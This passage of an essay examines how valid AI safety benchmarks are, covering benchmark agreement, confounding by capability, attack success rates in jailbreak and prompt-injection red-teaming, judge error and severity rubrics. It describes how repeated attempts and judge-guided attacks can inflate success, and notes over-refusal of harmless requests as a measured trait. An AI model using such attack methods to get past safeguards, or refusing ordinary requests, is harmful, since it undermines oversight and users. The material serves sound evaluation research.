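Whether two benchmarks agree can count for or against a claim of internal validity, since two tests of the same attribute should produce similar rankings. Their agreement is not external validation in Fenton's sense, however. A count of lines and a count of statements will probably rank programs almost identically, but this agreement does not predict which programs will fail. Two refusal benchmarks could also agree because they rely on the same faulty judge.

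### Separating the attribute from the method

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out two requirements for tests. *Convergent validity* means that measures of the same attribute correlate strongly, even when they use different methods. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different attributes correlate less strongly. To check both, Campbell and Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod* design, in which researchers measure every attribute with every method.

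For example, an evaluator might test a group of chatbots for refusing harmful requests and for avoiding stereotypes. Each attribute has one test with written replies, which a language model judges, and one with multiple-choice questions. The correlations, which are invented, might be:

| | Refusal, written | Stereotypes, written | Refusal, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes, written | 0.35 | | |
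| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.15 | |
| Stereotypes, multiple choice | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The two tests of refusal correlate at 0.60 and the two tests of stereotypes at 0.55. Both correlations should be clearly above zero and higher than those between tests of different attributes, and they are. Tests of different attributes correlate at 0.15 and 0.20 when their methods differ, and at 0.35 and 0.40 when they use the same method. If the two multiple-choice tests had correlated at 0.80 instead of 0.40, we would suspect that they mostly measured skill at multiple-choice questions.

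*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the design to ergonomic assessments, adds the criterion that the highest correlations should be the reliabilities, which measure how consistent each test's results are. A test that gives different results each time can't correlate closely with any other test.

The full design is feasible with language models. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used three methods to measure six facets of personality in models playing assigned characters. Scores for the same facet correlated at 0.73 on average across methods. Of 360 tests, 99% found a correlation clearly above zero, but only 68% passed all three checks. Respectfulness passed every time, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often failed the comparisons with other facets.

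### The 56-benchmark study

Safety benchmarks come from separate teams that did not plan a design like this. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 existing benchmarks, 39 of safety and 17 of capability. Researchers normally compare a new test with one already known to be valid, but hardly any AI benchmark has that status, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks.

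The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their creators set out to measure, giving similar aims a shared label. For instance, they labeled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as safety detection. This produced seven safety concepts and four capability concepts. They then ran the benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families.

They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended on the answer's format. In one of the latter, bAbI, models were instructed to reply with a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on those questions.

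Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.29 lower between those that shared a safety concept than between those that shared a capability concept. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore pick a benchmark labelled "bias" on which its model does well, even if the model would rank near the bottom on another benchmark with the same label.

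The item-level test used 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail items. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted the Rasch version of item response theory twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then used both fits to predict responses left out of the fitting. Separate abilities raised the AUC (the chance of ranking a random pass above a random failure) by 0.012 for pairs sharing a capability concept and by 0.032 for pairs sharing a safety concept. The larger gain for safety pairs is consistent with the rank correlations, but it is still small. The published confidence intervals are extremely narrow because they come from resampling the items, so they don't show how much the result would change with other models.

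The weak agreement also appears among newer models. The gap between capability and safety concepts was 0.21 for the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for the 26 released later.

The capability benchmarks, by contrast, agreed well, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with each other. With summarization excluded, the average correlation between two benchmarks was the same whether or not they were meant to measure the same concept. A high correlation between two reasoning tests is therefore weak evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

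Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) separated much more clearly. Models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Modeling them as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, compared with 0.021 for two refusal benchmarks. Part of that improvement may only reflect the fact that the shared-ability model can't represent two scores that move in opposite directions. Still, the negative correlation is what we would expect if chatbots differ mainly in how strict they are.

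### Score format and design

If bias benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, a gender score from one should agree with a gender score from another. Desai and colleagues found that scores from the same benchmark for different groups agreed far more than scores from different benchmarks for the same group, by 0.72 on average. The weak agreement between gender scores from different benchmarks is worrying. High agreement between one benchmark's gender and race scores is not suspicious in itself, since a model that relies on stereotypes about women may well stereotype other groups too.

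For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they also predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. With three formats (multiple choice, free text checked against a fixed answer, and free text graded by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With only two formats, grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

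These coefficients probably make the evidence about format look stronger than it is. In this comparison, all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and no other benchmarks do, so format and concept almost always vary together. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from SG-Bench, grouped with other multiple-choice tests and correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks, one of which consists of law school admission questions. We would expect this if format mattered more than concept, but it is only one test. Even for this test, the item-level analysis favoured separate abilities for the refusal test and each reasoning test.

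### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

The same data can show whether an individual benchmark fits its label. For BBQ, the multiple-choice bias test in HELM Safety, Desai and colleagues calculated the average size of its correlations with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted the average size of its correlations with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy behaved more like a reasoning score than a bias score. Ai2 also found that BBQ tracks general reasoning, using a different set of models.

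BBQ's questions suggest why. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it relies on a stereotype or because it misreads the text, and its accuracy would be the same either way. BBQ also has a bias score, but developers more often report accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

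The procedure does not relabel every safety benchmark as a test of capability. OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal, fit its existing label better than any of the three capability labels tried, by at least 0.52.

### Invalid tests or different definitions

When two benchmarks disagree, at least one must be wrong only if both are meant to put models in the same order, and a shared label does not guarantee this. DecodingTrust-Fair, one of the bias benchmarks in the study, has a model predict people's incomes and penalises differences between groups. Another benchmark with the same label rewards a model for treating groups differently when the situation warrants it. Both aims are defensible, and the same behaviour could raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on the other.

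Some concepts may also have parts that need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition. Doctors can use the total even if the signs are only weakly related. A safety index could work the same way. Low correlations between its parts would then be no objection, but the total would be an index defined by stipulation.

To decide between these explanations, an evaluator has to compare the definitions before looking at the scores. If two teams mean the same behaviour in the same kind of system, and their rankings still differ by more than chance, faulty measurement becomes the more likely explanation. Many benchmark papers describe their target too loosely to allow this comparison.

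Chance can considerably affect how well benchmark rankings agree when the tests are short or cover few models. Li and colleagues, who catalogued safety benchmarks for agents, compared 12 recent models on four of them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10. For four rankings, that means an average rank correlation of about −0.2. Two of the benchmarks test the same risk, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The other two test different risks, so W for all four is weak evidence of whether the two injection tests agree. One of the injection tests also used only 50 cases per model.

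*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correlation between two benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. The paper compares AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell safe from unsafe records of an agent's actions. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour. With 18 models, it was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

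Across the 18 models, the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it called nearly all of them unsafe. Wang and colleagues stress that this disagreement doesn't make either benchmark invalid, because they test different behaviour. Someone choosing a model therefore can't substitute one score for the other.

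### Confounding by size and capability

Strong agreement can mislead too, if a third variable drives both scores. In software, that variable was code size, because longer components tend to score higher on most metrics and to contain more faults. El Emam therefore insisted that anyone validating a metric against faults control for size in the statistical model, and warned that results would otherwise look too optimistic.

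He cites a study in which the correlations of various metrics with lines of code ranged from 0.563 to 0.968, and lines of code correlated with faults at 0.759. If size were the only link between a metric and faults, their correlation would be the product of the metric's correlation with lines of code and 0.759, which here gives values between 0.43 and 0.73. A metric could therefore seem to predict faults well while adding no information beyond the line count.

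For AI systems, the obvious counterpart to size is general capability. A more capable model may do better on two safety tests because it understands the questions, even if the tests have nothing else in common. The *partial correlation* estimates how strongly two scores are related when capability is held fixed. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the two safety scores, and r₁c and r₂c are their correlations with capability, the partial correlation is

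(r₁₂ − r₁c × r₂c) / √[(1 − r₁c²)(1 − r₂c²)]

Suppose two safety scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.8 and 0.7 with capability. Then

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.49)] = 0.04 / 0.428 ≈ 0.09

The agreement of 0.6 almost disappears among models of equal capability. For such models, a high score on one of these tests would barely help predict the score on the other.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this concern prominent. Ren and colleagues combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, the weighted sum that varied most across models. For 26 chat models, this score captured about 70% of the variation in the capability benchmarks. Among the safety benchmarks, it had a correlation of 0.82 with ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 with TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. By comparison, the capability benchmarks had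 an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Other safety scores fell as capability rose. Scores on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where higher was safer, had a correlation of −0.67 with capability. On BBQ, the correlation was 0.77 for questions whose text gives the answer and −0.37 for questions whose text leaves it open. Averaging accuracy across the two halves of BBQ combines these opposite trends, which may be another reason why average accuracy is a poor measure of bias.

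Two metrics computed from the same responses can also correlate differently with capability. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that models' scores on a test of general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with their average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with their accuracy on the safe records.

Desai and colleagues did not adjust for capability and acknowledge that a general ability may explain some of their results. Wang and colleagues adjusted for it using two tests of knowledge. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of each safety ranking that the knowledge ranking predicted, and correlated what was left. AgentHarm still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of harmful answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The two tests use different tasks and scoring procedures, so this is some of the better evidence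 that two safety tests measure something in common. But the estimate comes from 19 models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

### Separating capability from size and error

A control variable is also a measurement, and it may be a poor one. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor researchers extract from benchmark scores is often a proxy for model size. Methods that predict scores from size, meanwhile, ignore measurement error. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. This model removed the dominant factor that had tracked size, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the size-based method.

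In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They attributed about 40% of the variation in scores to model size and about 9% to who had submitted the model. They also separated a general ability from abilities specific to each benchmark. The relation between model size and raw scores varied a great deal across benchmarks and contributors, with a reliability of 0.53, where 1 means the relation is the same everywhere. The relation between size and estimated general ability was more consistent, with a reliability of 0.97. The study used capability benchmarks, so its results may not carry over to safety scores.

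Error in the control leaves part of the confounding in a safety comparison in place. In the worked example, suppose random noise made up a fifth of the variation in the capability scores. The correlations with capability would fall from 0.8 and 0.7 to about 0.72 and 0.63, and the partial correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.28. The two safety tests would seem much more closely related after controlling for capability, even though their own scores had not changed.

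### When capability is part of safety

Holding capability fixed can also remove part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Capability may be a cause of safe behaviour, as when a chatbot has to understand a coded request to see that it is harmful. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though such systems may do more damage when used maliciously. If the attribute is "recognises and refuses disguised harmful requests", understanding is part of it, and an evaluator who subtracts everything capability predicts will subtract some of the attribute.

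We can't tell from the correlations alone whether this has happened. The same figures of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and so the same partial correlation of 0.09, would arise if both tests measured one safety attribute, as intended, and that attribute itself correlated at about 0.97 with capability. To choose between the two explanations, we need an account of how capability affects the behaviour, such as the causal model that Fenton and Bieman wanted for software metrics.

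The case for adjusting scores for capability is stronger for bias benchmarks, because a model can lose points by misreading a short story rather than by being prejudiced. The case is also strong for AgentHarm, which counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A weak agent can therefore score well despite trying to do harm, and the score may fall when the same developer releases a more competent agent that is equally willing to help.

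The right comparison also depends on how the scores will be used. A company choosing a chatbot wants to know which one will refuse disguised requests, regardless of whether the refusals come from special safety training or from better understanding. A researcher testing whether a new training method improves safety needs to separate the two, because a larger model might have produced the same gain without the method.

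## Attack success rates and red-team rubrics as measures

A benchmark with fixed items at least gives every model the same test, whereas two attack success rates may differ only because one red team made more attempts, pursued easier goals or used a more lenient judge. Chouldechova and colleagues set out what an evaluator must specify and check before comparing such rates. Their examples come from jailbreaking, which can involve changing the system's settings as well as the request.

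### What an attack success rate estimates

An observed rate is an estimate, and its *estimand* is the exact quantity the evaluator wants to know. Chouldechova and colleagues define it by:

- the *success criterion* s, a precise rule for which responses count as undesirable;
- the *goal distribution* D, the population of harmful goals and how common each one is;
- the *conditions* C, which cover the attackers' resources, information and constraints.

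With one attempt per goal, the estimand is the probability that the response R to a randomly drawn goal P meets the criterion:

a = Pr[s(R; P) = 1], with P drawn from D under conditions C

Evaluators generally can't apply s or sample D perfectly, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of prompts in place of D. Either substitute can be wrong.

Two rates are comparable if their estimands are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and the observed rates estimate them accurately (*measurement validity*). In the medical example from the same paper, comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on standard care would lack conceptual coherence, and adding patients to the trial would not fix this.

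Attack success rates are often hard to compare between kinds of harm. If a chatbot's rate is 40% for adult content and 10% for crime, the prompts about crime may have been easier to refuse. The comparison makes sense if both sets of prompts are samples of what users really ask, because the difference then describes how the chatbot behaves in use.

### How the counting rule changes the quantity

Because an attack success rate usually counts the goals achieved, not the attacks that worked, it depends on how many attempts each goal gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

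1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the probability of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. The attack success rate would therefore be about 98% if an attack counts as successful when any of its 392 attempts succeeds.

In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported attack success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one, both on Llama 2 13B Chat. For their own method, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. For the established method, they generated one final response per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the two rates estimate different quantities, so comparing them can't show which method is more effective. A fairer comparison would give both methods 392 attempts per goal.

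Changing the counting rule can also reverse the order of two systems. Suppose Heron always complies with 10% of harmful goals and never with the rest, while Egret complies 2% of the time with every goal. With one attempt per goal, Heron's rate is 10% and Egret's is 2%. With 50 attempts, Heron's is still 10%, but Egret's is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Both results are correct, but a single ranking can't represent both resistance to one attempt and resistance to a persistent attacker, because these are different attributes.

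Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they reran Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 responses per goal under every setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The rate of at least one success rose with temperature because more goals went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

Results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 also depend heavily on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack on the model in a graphical interface, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The much slower rise suggests that some attacks had a far lower chance than others, so the single-attempt rate is a poor basis for predicting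 the rate after many attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%, and comparing it with 78.6% is coherent because both figures use the same counting rule.

Allowing many attempts per goal can make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, counting a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts succeeded, and reported a success rate of 0.88 for the best method on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the original, undisguised requests to the same model 50 times each at a high temperature and got 0.83. They used a different judge, so the 0.05 gap does not reliably measure what the best method adds. But they expected the two judges to agree on most responses, and most of the other methods had rates below 0.6 on this model. A researcher who proposes a new attack therefore needs to show that it beats simple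 repetition with the same number of attempts.

Even the names of the counting rules are unreliable. Suppose an attacker has three ready-made prompts that work on 50%, 30% and 20% of goals, and no two work on the same goal.

| Counting rule | Rate |
|---|---|
| One prompt, chosen at random for each goal | 33% |
| The best single prompt, used for every goal | 50% |
| Any of the three prompts works on the goal | 100% |

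Chu and colleagues used the name "Top-1" for the last of these rules, but another paper used it for the second. The success rate for the best single prompt also tends to be too high if the attacker chose that prompt using the same goals the evaluator scores it on. Testing the prompt on new goals avoids this.

### Harmful prompts that break no rule

An attack success rate can also be high because the requests were harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, each meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any attack, the models they tested answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and 80% to 94% in some categories. One prompt in the adult content category asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

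Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that one prompt clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, two clearly asked for something it allowed, and seven were borderline. Many of the prompts ask whether the model can do a task, such as writing scripts for calling voters, without naming a campaign or an audience. Llama 3 answered the prompt about scripts with a generic template. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented these rates as a failure to enforce an explicit prohibition.

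Other readers might classify some of the seven borderline prompts differently, but even a few harmless prompts can distort a low rate. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are harmless, and a chatbot answers all of them and 5% of the harmful ones. Its rate will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%. A chatbot that refuses the harmless prompts too would look much safer, although it might be just as likely to answer the harmful ones.

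Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as a failure of *face validity* (whether a measure looks reasonable) and *content validity* (whether the test items reflect what the test is meant to cover). Wallach and colleagues regard face validity as inherently subjective and want other evidence to support it. Here the written policy provides that evidence, because anyone can compare a prompt with it.

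Similar doubts apply to other prompt sets. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) took prompts from two categories of a public benchmark, automated decision-making and advice in regulated industries, and added variants with different names and places. Six language models classified the prompts, and five of them each rated between 45% and 81% as safe. The sixth rated only 13% as safe but put most of the rest in an intermediate "dual-use" category. A bank might still want its chatbot to refuse some of these requests, so the evaluator has to say whose policy defines harm.

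### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the prompts are sound and each goal gets one attempt. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. A fraction a of the attacks truly succeed, and the judge catches TPR of those. The remaining 1 − a fail, and the judge wrongly counts FPR of those. Therefore

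expected score = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In the example that Chouldechova and colleagues use, a judge is 80% accurate on the responses of two systems that are equally easy to attack:

| | True rate a | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

System B appears considerably less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this.

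A flawed judge can give wrong scores but still rank systems correctly if it has the same error rates on every system and TPR is greater than FPR. The formula can be rewritten as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a, so under these conditions the expected score rises in a straight line with the true rate. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), GPT-4 rated between 11% and 31% of each model's responses as harmful, while people rated between 26% and 57% as harmful, but both put the four models in the same order. If the error rates differ between systems, each system's score follows a different line, and the order may be wrong.

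Judge errors matter most for systems that are hard to attack. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a system whose true attack success rate is 2% has an expected score of 6.8%, and more than two-thirds of its recorded failures would be false alarms.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a language model judge. The same researchers noticed that both kinds of judge often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

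The error rates can also differ between two conditions of one experiment. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares an AI agent's responses with and without stored memories from earlier tasks. A person checked the judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of responses.

| | Unsafe, according to the person | Unsafe, according to the judge | Judge's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 9.7% | 13.3% | 4.5% |
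| With memory | 20.7% | 33.6% | 16.5% |

Memory increased the rate of unsafe responses by 11 percentage points according to the person's verdicts, but by 20 according to the judge's. The judge flagged almost all the unsafe responses in both conditions, so nearly all of the overestimate came from false positives.

### Correcting for judge error

If the error rates are known, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

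a = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for system B. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language model judges.

To find the error rates, people have to label a sample of responses that the judge has also assessed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in these labels as well as in the test. Suppose people label 100 successful and 100 failed attacks on system B and find a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. The paper's 95% interval for the corrected rate then runs from about 0.41 to 0.59, even with an unlimited number of attacks. The paper also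 shows how to narrow the interval by labelling more of whichever kind of response contributes most to the uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because it divides by TPR − FPR. If the TPR is 0.55 and the FPR is 0.45, a one-percentage-point error in the score becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

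Reusing one system's error rates to correct another system's score is also risky. If the evaluator corrected system B's score with the rates for system A, the result would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, which is further from the true 0.50 than the uncorrected 0.60. In the memory experiment, correcting the second condition with error rates from the first would give 32%, only slightly closer to the person's 21% than the judge's 34%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

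Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 392 safe responses 98% of the time. A completely resistant system attacked 392 times per goal would therefore appear to fail on nearly every goal. Attack methods that make many attempts, or that use a judge's verdicts to improve the next attempt, can succeed by finding the judge's mistakes.

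*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. The researchers ran five attack methods on four models and used one judge to flag responses that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged responses and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The researchers adjusted each method's success rate by multiplying it by the share of its flagged responses that were truly harmful. On one model, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest adjusted rate. The adjustment removes false positives but does not add the successes that the judge missed.

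The researchers also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and they were right only slightly more than half the time. But one judge had already labelled every response in the sample harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the sample contained few plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly. The results show that judges are unreliable on responses that look harmful, but they don't show how often judges are wrong across a whole test.

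### Averages of severity grades

Under pass-or-fail grading, a rude joke and a working weapon design count as equal failures, so some evaluators use a rubric with several levels. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) used five, from 1 for "not at all harmful" to 5 for "extremely harmful". The levels are only ordinal unless someone has shown that the steps between them are equal, and averaging the grades relies on equal steps.

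Suppose two of Heron's responses receive grades of 1 and 5, and two of Egret's receive 2 and 3. Heron's average is 3.0 and Egret's is 2.5, so Heron seems more harmful. Renumbering the five levels as 1, 4, 4.5, 4.8 and 5 preserves their order and leaves Heron's average at 3.0, but raises Egret's to (4 + 4.5) / 2 = 4.25. Egret now seems more harmful, although no response or judgement has changed.

We can see why by writing the average in terms of the share of responses at or above each level. If the levels have the values v₁ to v₅, and Sₖ is the share of responses at level k or higher, then

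average = v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)S₂ + (v₃ − v₂)S₃ + (v₄ − v₃)S₄ + (v₅ − v₄)S₅

Each numerical gap between neighbouring levels acts as a weight. The original numbering gives every step a weight of 1. The second numbering gives the step from "not at all harmful" to "mildly harmful" a weight of 3 and the other three steps a combined weight of 1. Most people would find the second set of weights absurd for harm because of a moral judgement about how much worse each level is, which the grades don't contain.

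The shares do not depend on the numbering. Half of Heron's responses are at level 4 or above and none of Egret's are, whatever numbers the levels have. But the choice of cutoff still matters:

| Responses at or above | Heron | Egret |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Level 3 | 50% | 50% |
| Level 4 | 50% | 0% |
| Level 5 | 50% | 0% |

Egret is worse at the first cutoff, the two are equal at the second, and Heron is worse at the others. An evaluator who reports only one share should therefore choose the cutoff before seeing the results and explain why that cutoff matters.

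If one chatbot had at least as large a share as the other at every level, and a larger share at some level, the formula would give it a higher average under every numbering that keeps the levels in order. Evaluators can make this easy to check by publishing the full distribution of grades. When the distributions cross, as Heron's and Egret's do, the evaluator has to defend a set of weights or report that the rubric alone doesn't rank the two chatbots.

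Rubrics with the same number of levels may also measure different attributes. Van Doren and Ford asked people to consider the possible real-world impact of each response. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the five levels run from explicit refusal to full compliance, and instructions that would fail in practice can still get the highest grade. Full compliance with a request for a mildly insulting poem could score 5 on this compliance rubric but 2 on Van Doren and Ford's. The compliance rubric is suitable for studying whether safeguards hold, while Van Doren and Ford's is better for studying how dangerous the responses are.

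### How well judges agree

High agreement between judges can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two judges each call 95% of responses safe at random, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, without having read anything. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

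Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar interpretation and works for any number of judges.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, asked six language models to judge the same responses. The judges' safety verdicts matched 92% of the time on English responses about violence, crime and similar topics, with an alpha of 0.60. They matched 74% of the time on regulated advice and automated decisions, but alpha was −0.04. This was partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the second group unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges rated most of them safe. This looks more like a disagreement over the success criterion than careless grading, and a better judge would not settle the disagreement.

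A judge's agreement with people also depends on the system under test. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the judge Llama Guard agreed with people on 79% of responses from Qwen3-8B and 93% of those from Llama 3.1-8B. Corrected for chance, the difference was much larger, with kappas of 0.12 and 0.83. An evaluator who had validated this judge only on Llama 3.1-8B would have greatly overestimated its reliability on Qwen3-8B.

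Other results are more favourable. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a comparison in which two language models and three people graded 80 examples from 1 to 5. The models and people chose exactly the same grade as often as the people did with each other. For models' written reasoning, models agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between a language model and people for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with lower agreement on graded scores. These results show that language models can apply some rubrics about as consistently as people, but they do not show how well the same judges would do with other systems, attacks or kinds of harm.

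Human graders also disagree, and not only through carelessness. The 17 people who graded responses for Van Doren and Ford agreed well overall, with an alpha of about 0.80. Agreement was lower for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the researchers attribute to its many refusals. When almost every response deserves the same grade, a chance-corrected statistic can be low even if graders rarely disagree. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two models in ten languages by government AI institutes, in which annotators occasionally changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again. In some languages, models gave a warning and then partial harmful instructions, responses that are hard to classify as simply safe or unsafe.

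In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to fairly high harm. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and those with more education tended to give lower ones. Personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts, so the raters were not simply expressing fixed personal attitudes. The researchers chose many borderline prompts, so ordinary test sets may produce less disagreement. Even so, if verdicts on borderline cases depend partly on who does the rating, the choice of raters is part of the success criterion.

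Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that, for several kinds of request, the model judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with people. Adding judges reduces independent errors but does not help when all the judges make the same mistake.

### One failure as proof

Much of this is unnecessary when red teaming is used to show that a failure can occur. If a developer claims that Heron never reveals a customer's password, one transcript in which it does so refutes the claim, and the evaluator doesn't need a distribution of goals, a limit on attempts or a scale of severity. A person can read the transcript instead of relying on a judge's average accuracy, and the developer can use it to find and fix the weakness.

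An existence proof still requires a success criterion. In June 2026, shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. To resolve a dispute of this kind, the two sides first have to agree on what would count as a jailbreak, preferably before anyone starts looking for one. More attempts or a better estimate of the success rate can't replace that agreement.

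Failing to find a problem is much weaker evidence than finding one. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be about 1.5% per attempt. That bound would not apply to a different attack or a less restricted environment.

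## Whether scores predict behaviour and harm outside the test

Most people who read a safety score want to know what the system will do after release. Fenton used the term "external validation" for comparing the score with evidence from outside the test.

### Outcomes to compare a score with

A developer could compare Heron's 92% refusal rate with at least three kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | How people observe it | Main difficulty |
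|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in real use | The developer samples real conversations and a judge grades the replies | Outsiders rarely have access to the conversations, and judges make mistakes |
| Help given to would-be misusers | Researchers give some volunteers a model and others only the internet, then compare what they achieve | Trials are slow, and volunteers may differ from real misusers |
| Recorded incidents | Users, journalists and developers report what went wrong | Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported |

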